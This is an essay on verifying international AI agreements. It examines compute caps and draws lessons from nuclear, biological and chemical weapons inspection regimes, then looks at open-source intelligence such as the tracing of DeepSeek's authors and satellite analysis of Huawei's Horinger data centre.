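Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the largest users of compute. Governments can therefore address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing those few developers, and can prepare defences before others catch up. This argument assumes that the leaders can keep increasing their compute. A cap holds their compute budgets fixed while the access effect continues, so smaller developers and violators move closer to what the leaders are allowed to do. The lead can also disappear immediately if a leader releases its model's parameters. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run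 on a few, and counting training chips won't help once copies are in circulation.

The parties could respond by lowering the threshold every year. When a dangerous project needs 3,200 chips, the Verifier can concentrate on large data centres. At 120 chips, it would have to inspect many universities and medium-sized companies, and at eight, individual research groups. Each reduction adds places to search, subjects more innocent people to inspection and exposes more secrets. Baker and colleagues avoid a very low threshold partly because it could intrude on consumer hardware. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as another option, but accepts that if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

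A cap's useful life can be roughly estimated from how long efficiency gains would take to shrink the example's 3,200-chip project to eight H100s, a cluster Scher regards as effectively undetectable. That 400-fold reduction takes about five and a half years if efficiency triples each year, a little over two and a half if it grows tenfold, and nearly thirteen if it grows 1.6-fold. If a capability initially takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the parties have about four more years at the threefold rate, or two more at the tenfold rate. Checks would start to miss some projects well before these periods end, since a cluster of 100 chips is also hard to find.

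Baker and colleagues accept that states probably can't prevent a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models while governments build defences, and slow the growth of computing power if the defences take longer than expected. Barnett wants to preserve the option of a halt, and argues that a halt of more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well. Those restrictions would slow the research that causes the erosion, but the Verifier would then have to find out what researchers are working on, which chip monitoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

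## How did nuclear inspectors extend their work from material to research?

Nuclear inspectors have collected information about research since the late 1990s. Before that they mainly counted uranium and plutonium, and they missed a secret programme in Iraq that employed thousands of people.

Experts had doubted that inspection would be enough long before then. In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not do it. (The document is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the committee's chairman and the consultants' chairman.)

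Their main reason was that nuclear power and nuclear bombs require many of the same steps. If states may take those steps for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out what each state intends, and rivals will go on suspecting each other. Inspection would also need a large staff. A uranium enrichment plant of one type would require about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people as well as check instruments. Barnard and colleagues thought it especially important to check where scientists, technologists and probably students worked, and expected Americans to dislike this as much as anyone. They doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could hardly look for a factory that used a principle they didn't know about.

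*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Anyone else who opened a mine, for whatever purpose, would then be breaking the rules, which the report called a "red light". The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. If clay or iron could do the same, according to the report, protection would be vastly more difficult.

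The plan also required sharing knowledge. The State Department committee estimated that giving other governments the information they needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb project by as much as a year. In the terms used earlier, B could fall from 60 months to as few as 48. States never set up the authority.

### Counting declared material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its accounts with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras.

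This is a much better test of whether a declaration is correct than of whether it is complete. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it found its information inadequate, but it needed some reason to ask. In Iraq, it had safeguarded the highly enriched fuel of two reactors. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, the press had speculated for years about secret work, but there was no hard information. National governments held the little additional information that existed.

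### What Iraq had hidden

Between June and September 1991, inspectors in Iraq found two undeclared industrial-scale plants built to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. Iraq had stripped equipment from its sites and refused inspectors access to the places where the equipment was hidden, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports an estimate by David Kay, who led some of the inspections, that the nuclear programme involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The United States had used the electromagnetic method during the Second World War and then abandoned it, and the details had been public for decades.

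The fullest account of how Iraq gathered knowledge abroad comes from Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in its nuclear programme. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) draws on his written report and three interviews with him. Albright and O'Neill found the report deficient and the interviews inconsistent in places, and Hamza did not respond when they raised these problems, so the details are uncertain.

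By his account, Iraq ordered several million dollars' worth of books and journals. In 1984 an agent used a student's identity card at the University of Wisconsin library to photocopy about 300 reports. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar brought home the software library of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which included American programs for designing magnets. Two Iraqis attended an open conference on detonation in Oregon in 1989 and learned which materials, tests and suppliers to look for. Iraq also tried to buy a Russian accelerator, partly so that the engineers who came to install it would unknowingly help with the enrichment magnets.

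Iraq found documents easier to get than skill. It sent ten students to Arizona to study lasers, and none came back. It didn't hire foreign experts on bomb explosives, because their presence might have exposed the programme. Hamza said that Iraq could buy equipment easily but had trouble installing and maintaining it. His colleagues decided that the equations in one American textbook were wrong, so they distrusted other published figures and ran their own experiments, which showed that many of the figures were correct.

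Much, but not all, of this was lawful. Iraq used front companies to disguise who was buying, and some of the reports it obtained carried American classification stamps. Its intelligence service took part in the secret programme, which Iraq denied until inspectors confronted it with documents, according to United Nations (1997). Still, most of the steps looked like ordinary science or trade. Albright and O'Neill conclude that the plan behind Iraq's search of open sources mattered, and that the search by itself should not have caused concern. No single library, university or supplier could see that plan.

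### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the agency's governing board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) extends a state's declarations well beyond nuclear material. The table lists the parts closest to research and trade.

| What the state reports | Strength of the duty | How often |
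|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls | Must report | Yearly |
| Similar private research on enrichment, reprocessing and some waste | "Every reasonable effort" | Yearly |
| Theoretical or basic research | None | Never |
| The scale of 15 manufacturing and construction activities, such as assembling centrifuges | Must report | Yearly |
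| Exports of listed equipment and materials, with the destination | Must report | Quarterly |
| Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Must report | Yearly |

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of steps from preparing uranium to treating spent fuel. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains that research on the cycle matters even where there is no uranium to count, because engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced level before they put any uranium in it.

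The guidelines suggest two questions for deciding whether research is basic: would it have a direct application if it succeeded, and would that application help develop one of the listed nuclear processes? A state should report a project only if both answers are yes. It should report measurements of chemical reaction rates made to design a reprocessing plant, but not similar chemistry done to recover a medical isotope. It should also report feasibility studies and computer simulations if they address one of the listed processes.

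A declaration is short. One of the guidelines' examples, set in an invented country called Ruritania, describes a study of laser enrichment in a few lines. The state gives the project's title, address, purpose and progress, its own connection to the work, and any foreign partners. It doesn't have to name the researchers or hand over their results.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) uses meeting records to show that governments argued at length over private research. The first draft covered all fuel-cycle research that a government knew about. Germany objected that many independent bodies in industry and science planned such work, mostly without having to register it. Japan said it could not guarantee the accuracy of what companies told it. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop the reporting of research without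 nuclear material. The United States and most other speakers at first opposed a weaker duty for private work, but the committee adopted one, which required governments to make "every reasonable effort" to report it. The committee's chairman insisted that this meant a very serious effort, while Mexico warned that the phrase might create loopholes.

The access rules are a similar compromise. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already inspecting there. They can visit a declared research laboratory with 24 hours' notice, but only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and they normally have to let the state explain first. If the state can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency by other means. The state can also ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets or sensitive designs as long as inspectors can still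 do their job.

The agency may also take samples of soil, water or dust at other locations it chooses, including ones the state never declared. Enrichment tends to leave particles that a laboratory can identify, so a sample can contradict a declaration even after the equipment is gone.

### From declarations to a judgement about a state

The Protocol forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Analysts instead compare each declaration with the state's other declarations and with everything else the agency knows, including information on procurement. For example, one state might report selling nuclear-grade graphite to a company in another state, which has declared no reactor work at that company. The sale may be legal and the declaration honest, but the mismatch gives the agency a reason to ask for an explanation, and to request a visit if the answer doesn't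 resolve it.

Scientific papers can also reveal nuclear activities that a state has not declared. In the early 2000s, the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs of unreported nuclear experiments in publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority. The agency asked Egypt about them, and in 2005 it told its board that Egypt had failed to declare some material and activities. Egypt's scientists had published openly, which the staff of a secret weapons project would be much less likely to do.

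If the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity in a state, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force, according to European Union (2026). For states without the broader conclusion, the agency can confirm only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

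Some governments distrust this kind of judgement. In the 2010s the agency began extending its practice of planning inspections around a state as a whole. Russia and others objected that this gave officials too much discretion and could let political bias or foreign intelligence determine who was inspected. In reports to its board in 2013 and 2014, the agency replied that it would use objective factors, such as a state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities.

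The critics are partly right about intelligence, since the agency depended on national governments for its first leads in Iraq. But inspectors who rely only on declared material will spend most of their time in the states that declare the most, rather than in states like Iraq, which had declared little and hidden a great deal.

### States that refuse or suspend

No state has to accept the Protocol. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no Protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

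Iran applied the Protocol for several years without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending all cooperation with the agency (Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026) describes the consequences). The agency replied that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances" (Dawn, *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors still don't know what happened to the uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%, which the European Union put at 440 kilograms.

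Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and said the agency must keep what it learns confidential. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A state that expects an attack has a real reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, though Iran may also be using the threats as an excuse.

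When a state shuts inspectors out, other states can see it and are warned, but they can't tell from the refusal how much time they have. The agency was due to make its first visit to a newly disclosed enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began, and had to cancel.

### What could carry over to AI

For AI, the most useful part of the Protocol may be its requirement that states declare research even when it uses no controlled material. If an agreement required states to declare work on methods for training frontier models, any undeclared project would be a violation. This would be a weaker version of the red light of 1946, in which the Verifier would have to find the project but would not have to prove its purpose.

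The definition would be harder to write for AI. The agency's two questions exclude most of physics and chemistry because few projects help to develop a fuel cycle. In machine learning, a more efficient training method may help both a hospital's image classifier and a frontier model, so much of the field's applied research could qualify. Negotiators could limit the duty to experiments above a certain size, but they would then miss many of the small experiments that, as Barnett found, have produced important methods.

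Private companies do most frontier AI research in the United States, and an AI agreement worded like the Protocol would put much of it under the weaker duty. But the agency's guidelines count a licence as state involvement, so if a government had to license each frontier project, the same wording would put those projects under the stronger duty. The government would need new powers over its companies. Germany resisted taking on such powers in the 1990s, but a government licensing frontier AI projects would have far fewer companies to deal with.

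Such rules have also rarely been applied to the strongest powers. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons chose which of the Protocol's measures to accept. The UK's text, for example, limits research declarations to work done for, with or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. Two of the five, the United States and China, would be the main parties to most proposed AI agreements, and each would have to accept more than the Protocol requires of it.

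Chips are only a partial substitute for uranium as something for inspectors to track. Inspectors can count both, but the IAEA has for decades used the same figure for the amount from which a state might make a bomb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. That decline brings the problem closer to the one the consultants of 1946 were glad not to face, in which the key ingredient is as common as clay. Chips are also reusable, and their use leaves no equivalent of uranium dust. Without a reliable log, inspectors could not tell a chip that spent three months on a forbidden training run from one used to answer customers' questions.

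A judgement about a whole state would suit AI better, because it can combine weak evidence from chip sales, electricity use, papers and declarations. But the agency gives its conclusions only once a year, which could be too slow for AI because a violator may need only months to catch up. An AI inspectorate would need reports at least as frequent as the Protocol's quarterly export declarations, and the right to act on a mismatch as soon as it found one.

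## What have declarations achieved for biological and chemical weapons?

The main ingredients of biological weapons are common, a problem that the consultants of 1946 were glad to avoid. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of research institutes, a violator could work in a small, easily hidden site with ordinary laboratory equipment such as fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-dryers. Much of the knowledge needed is in published papers. The ban also depends on purpose, so a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

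The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a support unit with four staff. It is the closest precedent for AI research, where most knowledge is open and small experiments need little special equipment.

### Forms instead of inspections

In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. These are meant to reduce suspicion, but no inspectors check what a state reports. The reports first covered four topics (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The parties expanded them in 1991 and last revised them in 2011. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. The last column of the table lists what a similar form might cover for AI.

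| Form | What the state reports | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, especially those for the most dangerous germs | Large data centres and frontier laboratories |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | Military and intelligence AI projects |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Serious AI incidents |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish | Laboratories' publication policies |
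| D (dropped in 2011) | Contacts between scientists, such as conferences and exchanges | The same |
| E | Laws and regulations | The same |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Past training runs |
| G | Factories that make vaccines | Commercial data centres that could switch to training |

Form A comes closest to a register of research. For each defence laboratory, the state gives the number of staff, their disciplines, the funding source, the publication policy and a list of the year's public papers. Other governments can check these answers against each other. For example, if a laboratory reported 200 scientists and two papers, they could reasonably ask what the scientists were working on.

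Form C reflects the idea that a country can do less secret work if its biologists publish freely. But the state describes only its publication policy on the form, and it can encourage publication in most of its laboratories while forbidding it in a few.

States used Form D to list planned conferences and other opportunities for scientific exchange so that foreign scientists could take part. In 2011 Belgium proposed modifying the form, according to records from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), but the parties deleted the form instead. They probably saw little use for it once organisers were announcing conferences online. Deleting it made little difference to verification, because it had never recorded what scientists told one another at these meetings.

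### Who reports, and who reads the reports

In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submitted reports, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. The number of reports rose to a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, the convention's support unit had received 108 reports for that year from the 189 parties (57%) and expected a new record.

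*The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a United Nations transcript of a meeting in Geneva, records the unit's chief describing how more parties came to report. The unit had run 55 training events since 2022, and the number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Voluntary contributions paid for most of this work, and the chief warned that the gains could be reversed if the money stopped.

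Few officials regularly read other countries' reports. The support unit surveyed about 60 people at a workshop for the national officials who handle the reports. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' submissions, and 59% said they hardly ever or never did. In 2025, 65% of the reporting states let only other governments see their reports, so academics and campaigners, who might have had more time to study them, could not. The support unit counts the reports but doesn't analyse their contents, though Switzerland has proposed that it should.

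The officials who fill in the forms often have no legal power to demand information from other ministries or laboratories. The chief told delegates that the measures were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Shearer and colleagues go further and write that the measures have not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance. Preparing a form can still help a government carry out the convention at home, according to CBW Events, which reports on the Geneva meetings. To fill in Form A, for example, officials have to find out which laboratories their country has.

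### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. It also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while the treaty was in force, employing tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

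In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The outbreak was the kind of anomaly that states would later be asked to report on Form B, but outsiders could not determine its cause.

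Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1991 British and American experts visited several of the sites. Their hosts denied that the institutes had worked on weapons, but the visitors left more convinced that they had. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994 a team of scientists showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on a single day.

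Russia told the 2025 meeting in Geneva that it had taken part in the information exchange every year since 1987. If so, Moscow filed reports for several years while the programme continued. Russia did not declare the programme until 1992, when it used the new Form F after Yeltsin's admission.

In the warning margin, D was about 14 years, from the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection. D would still have been four years if others had correctly interpreted the outbreak at once. A violator of an AI agreement might need only months. The case is not a full test of declarations, because the exchange began 12 years after the treaty did and nobody had a right to check the declarations. But it shows that a government willing to break the treaty was also willing to submit declarations.

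### Why the protocol failed in 2001

After the Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add checks to it. Experts had assessed 21 possible measures by 1993, and negotiators met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, 2022). By the end, their draft contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets marking disputed wording. The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text instead.

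The draft protocol had three main elements, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. States would have to declare activities and facilities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes. Inspectors would make routine visits to declared facilities without needing evidence of a violation. A party could request a short-notice investigation of a suspicious site, outbreak or alleged attack.

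On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and refused to support further negotiations. American officials argued that the text would not work. The Acronym Institute reported that one of them said biological weapons sites have no outward signs and an international body would lack the secret intelligence needed to uncover illegal intent. The United States also wanted to protect its biological defence work, and its drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would expose trade secrets.

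Supporters of the protocol argued that declarations, visits and investigations together would make any government less sure that it could hide a programme, even if these measures couldn't prove a country innocent. They said that visits could also clear up doubts about honest states, and that a refusal would be informative. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the negotiations said that the compromise text should be the basis for a protocol, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

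The Soviet case partly supports both sides. Visits in 1991 produced useful evidence despite the hosts' denials, but the visitors knew where to go because a defector had told them. The American decision may not have been the only obstacle to agreement. In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had asked to return to the bracketed draft, and some observers believe their demands would have blocked agreement anyway.

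The parties took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had settled the section on confidence-building measures but were still arguing over whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding. Even if they agreed on the whole report, it would only set up another group to discuss verification.

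The working group decides by consensus, and the passages it has agreed lapse if the whole report fails. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Consensus can fail over much smaller matters. BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure for their three-day annual meeting in December 2025, which ended on its first day.

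### How the chemical convention checks industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. A permanent body with its own inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verifies compliance. The ban covers the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what companies must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. The table gives the main annual thresholds.

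| Category | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their close relatives, with few other uses | Sarin | Very small amounts; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in total | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Usually 1 tonne | Usually 10 tonnes |
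| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many industrial solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

At a plant, inspectors compare the declaration with the equipment and the records, and they can take samples. Scher notes that they also have an explicit right to interview staff. However, a representative of the host state sits in on the interview and can object to questions that seem irrelevant to the inspection.

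Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry inspections a year, roughly 170 of them at plants that made unlisted organic chemicals. Around 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so the average site could expect a visit about once every 20 years, though inspectors visited riskier sites more often. The convention's greatest achievement is disarmament. By July 2023, states had destroyed all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors had verified the destruction.

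These checks did not stop Syria from cheating. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction, but the OPCW later found gaps in the declaration and concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again.

A challenge inspection is the remedy for such a case. The party requesting one names the site, and the OPCW's executive council can block the request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The host must let inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what they see.

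No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even over Syria. A government that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a request in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some violators, but there is no way to tell how many.

### What an AI agreement could copy

The biological forms would be easy to adapt for AI, and states could begin exchanging them before agreeing on inspections. But they should make the reports compulsory and pay a staff to compare them from year to year. A laboratory that doubled its researchers but stopped publishing papers would then at least attract attention. The parties would also need a right to visit, as the Soviet reports show.

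Several features of the chemical convention would carry over too. Negotiators could set rules by the size of a training run, requiring developers to declare smaller runs and accept inspections of larger ones. Inspectors could choose some sites at random, as the OPCW does, and have the same right to interview staff. A challenge inspection would be useful against the hidden data centre in the mine, since its owner would struggle to remove 20,000 chips within 108 hours. It would be much less useful against hidden research, because a developer could move or delete the files in minutes.

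The schedules would be harder to copy for AI because they list substances that chemists can name and identify in a sample. Sarin is the same molecule in every country, and its lethal dose does not change over time. A training method is harder to define because a developer can change it slightly or describe it differently. Violators could also learn from a detailed public list of forbidden methods which ones work. Even the chemical schedules are hard to keep current. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. For AI, negotiators could list types of chip and sizes of training run, though they would have to revise the sizes as methods improved.

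Companies may be another obstacle. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who believed chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their industry's role in chemical weapons. Drug and biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and never accepted routine inspections. AI developers are more like the drug companies, since inspections could expose their methods.

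## What can open sources reveal?

AI developers may refuse inspectors, but they still publish papers, advertise jobs and put up buildings that satellites can photograph. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the systematic analysis of such public material. It doesn't require anyone's consent, so states could use it to monitor an AI agreement from the first day. Nuclear inspectors already read scientific papers for signs of undeclared work, as they did with papers from Egypt.

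### What each kind of record shows

The table lists the main public sources, with rough delays, that an analyst could use to judge whether a laboratory in another country is catching up with the frontier.

| Source | What it shows | Delay | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and affiliation records | Who works together, and where they worked before | Months after a move, when the next paper appears | Mixes up people with the same name; misses those who don't publish |
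| Job notices | Skills and equipment a laboratory needs | Days, often before the work starts | Vague wording; posts that nobody fills |
| Professional profiles | Past and present employers | Weeks to years | Workers write their own; few cover staff in China |
| Patents | Inventors, and methods a company wants to protect | Usually 18 months after filing | Misses methods that companies keep secret |
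| Procurement notices | Chips or servers that a public body wants to buy | Days, often before delivery | Cancelled orders; secret purchases |
| Company filings | Spending, subsidiaries, large contracts | One to four months after the period | Totals that don't separate out AI; little from private companies |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Days to months | Can't show the chips or what they compute |
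| Tests of released models | What a model can do | Days after release | Misses unreleased models |

Job notices, procurement notices and pictures of building sites can appear before a project starts, while the other sources mostly describe what has already happened. If a laboratory advertises for engineers to keep 10,000 chips running, an analyst can start looking for the chips. A patent application that stays secret for 18 months may be published too late, since a violator could build a forbidden model in less time. Tests of released models are quick and produced the estimates of how far followers lag, but they don't show how a follower caught up.

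Official lists of names can also be useful. Imbrie and Fedasiuk used Chinese records of a scholarship for self-funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers abroad. About a third of the 2,500 people who won it between 2014 and 2018 were in the United States, so an American agency that checked only American universities would have missed most of them. Similarly, an investment database that researchers had compiled by hand showed that 65% of the money Chinese companies had put into foreign technology firms since 2014 had gone to countries other than the United States.

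### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tried to trace everyone behind DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. The two Stanford researchers collected the names of the 223 people listed on five papers that DeepSeek posted between January 2024 and January 2025, the last on its reasoning model R1. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers and their authors, and found profiles for 211 and affiliation histories for 201. They then used software to order each person's affiliations by year and country.

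Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. These 49 had been at 65 American institutions, none of which had hosted more than three of them, so no institution could have noticed the pattern from its own records.

The missing histories make little difference to the main finding. If all 22 people without one had worked abroad, the share who had never left China would be 50%, and if none had, it would be 60%. A more serious problem is that OpenAlex relies on software to decide which papers belong to the same person, and many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 scholars in China and found that 87 had more than one OpenAlex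 identity and 72 had none. One profile, under the name Zhiguo Zhang, listed three unrelated sets of institutions and probably combined three people. (Zhao and Chen built their own reference data with AI agents that searched the web, so their counts are approximate too.)

Zegart and Johnston don't estimate how many of their profiles were wrong, but their list of American institutions suggests that some were. It includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and FuelCell Energy, which are unlikely affiliations for people who build language models. It also includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. The software may have picked up both names from the small print of a paper. The study also records Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as moving between China and the United States several times, although published accounts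 of his life describe him studying and working in China.

When OpenAlex merges two people's records, it can only add institutions to a profile. The authors therefore probably look more international than they are, and the true share who never left China may be above 55%. Splitting one person's record in two has the opposite effect, but Zhao and Chen's results suggest that this is less common in computing and electronics. In those fields, OpenAlex found more than 90% of scholars' papers, though it often credited them with other people's papers too.

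Merging also casts doubt on the finding that authors with American experience were the most accomplished. They had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors. But a profile that combines two people has more institutions and more citations than either person, so the same pattern could appear even if time in America made no difference. Of the 197 people listed on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 47 were not researchers and worked only on labelling data or on business and compliance.

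Johnston and Zegart's update, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, covers seven DeepSeek papers and their 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. That share barely changed from the 2025 study, but the proportion of authors without a known history rose from 10% to 24%. The data can also be unstable. The core group, those who appear on every paper, should be the same 31 people in both studies, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Records showed only Chinese institutions for 14 of them in 2025, but for only ten in 2026. All 31 were still contributing to DeepSeek's papers, so changes in the catalogue are a more likely explanation than four people moving abroad.

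The original study came out three months after R1, too late to serve as a warning. But an analyst who started with the first paper's 86 authors could have known a year before R1 whom to watch. There is fairly strong evidence that most of them trained in China. How much the others learned abroad is unknown, because a year at an American university could teach someone a great deal about training language models or nothing.

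Errors of this kind can harm individuals when officials use the data to screen them. OpenAlex reports in *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that it checked 192 bodies on government watch lists and removed 6,191 false links to them. For example, its software had linked a small American biotechnology company to a Russian institute with a nearly identical acronym. OpenAlex tells analysts never to treat a match as proof of a connection, and to read the affiliation as the author wrote it.

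### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Data centres are easier to trace because they are large and stay in one place. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find them through news reports, company announcements and databases, then examine satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers count the cooling units and use data on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From that they work out how much power the computers inside can draw.

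In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers, so they excluded it as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

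They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured smudges, which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording. These signs suggested that three of the four buildings were running. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government notice of a completion filing from around 23 September 2026, and allows three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

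No image showed the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their types and numbers from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips reach a data centre four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that the three running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000).

Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about 12% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Cottier and Bye call the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is therefore good enough to compare the two countries' biggest sites, but much too coarse to test compliance with a cap on training, because the range spans more than thirty times the 3,200 chips used in the earlier example. Huawei could run a project of that size inside Horinger without any visible change.

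The images give early warning of construction. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Analysts can also detect exaggerated announcements. In August, Global Times reported in *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) that another campus in Inner Mongolia was complete and operating. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues visited it in September and found that the builders had delivered a first phase of 120 megawatts and the rest was still under construction (*We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, 2026).

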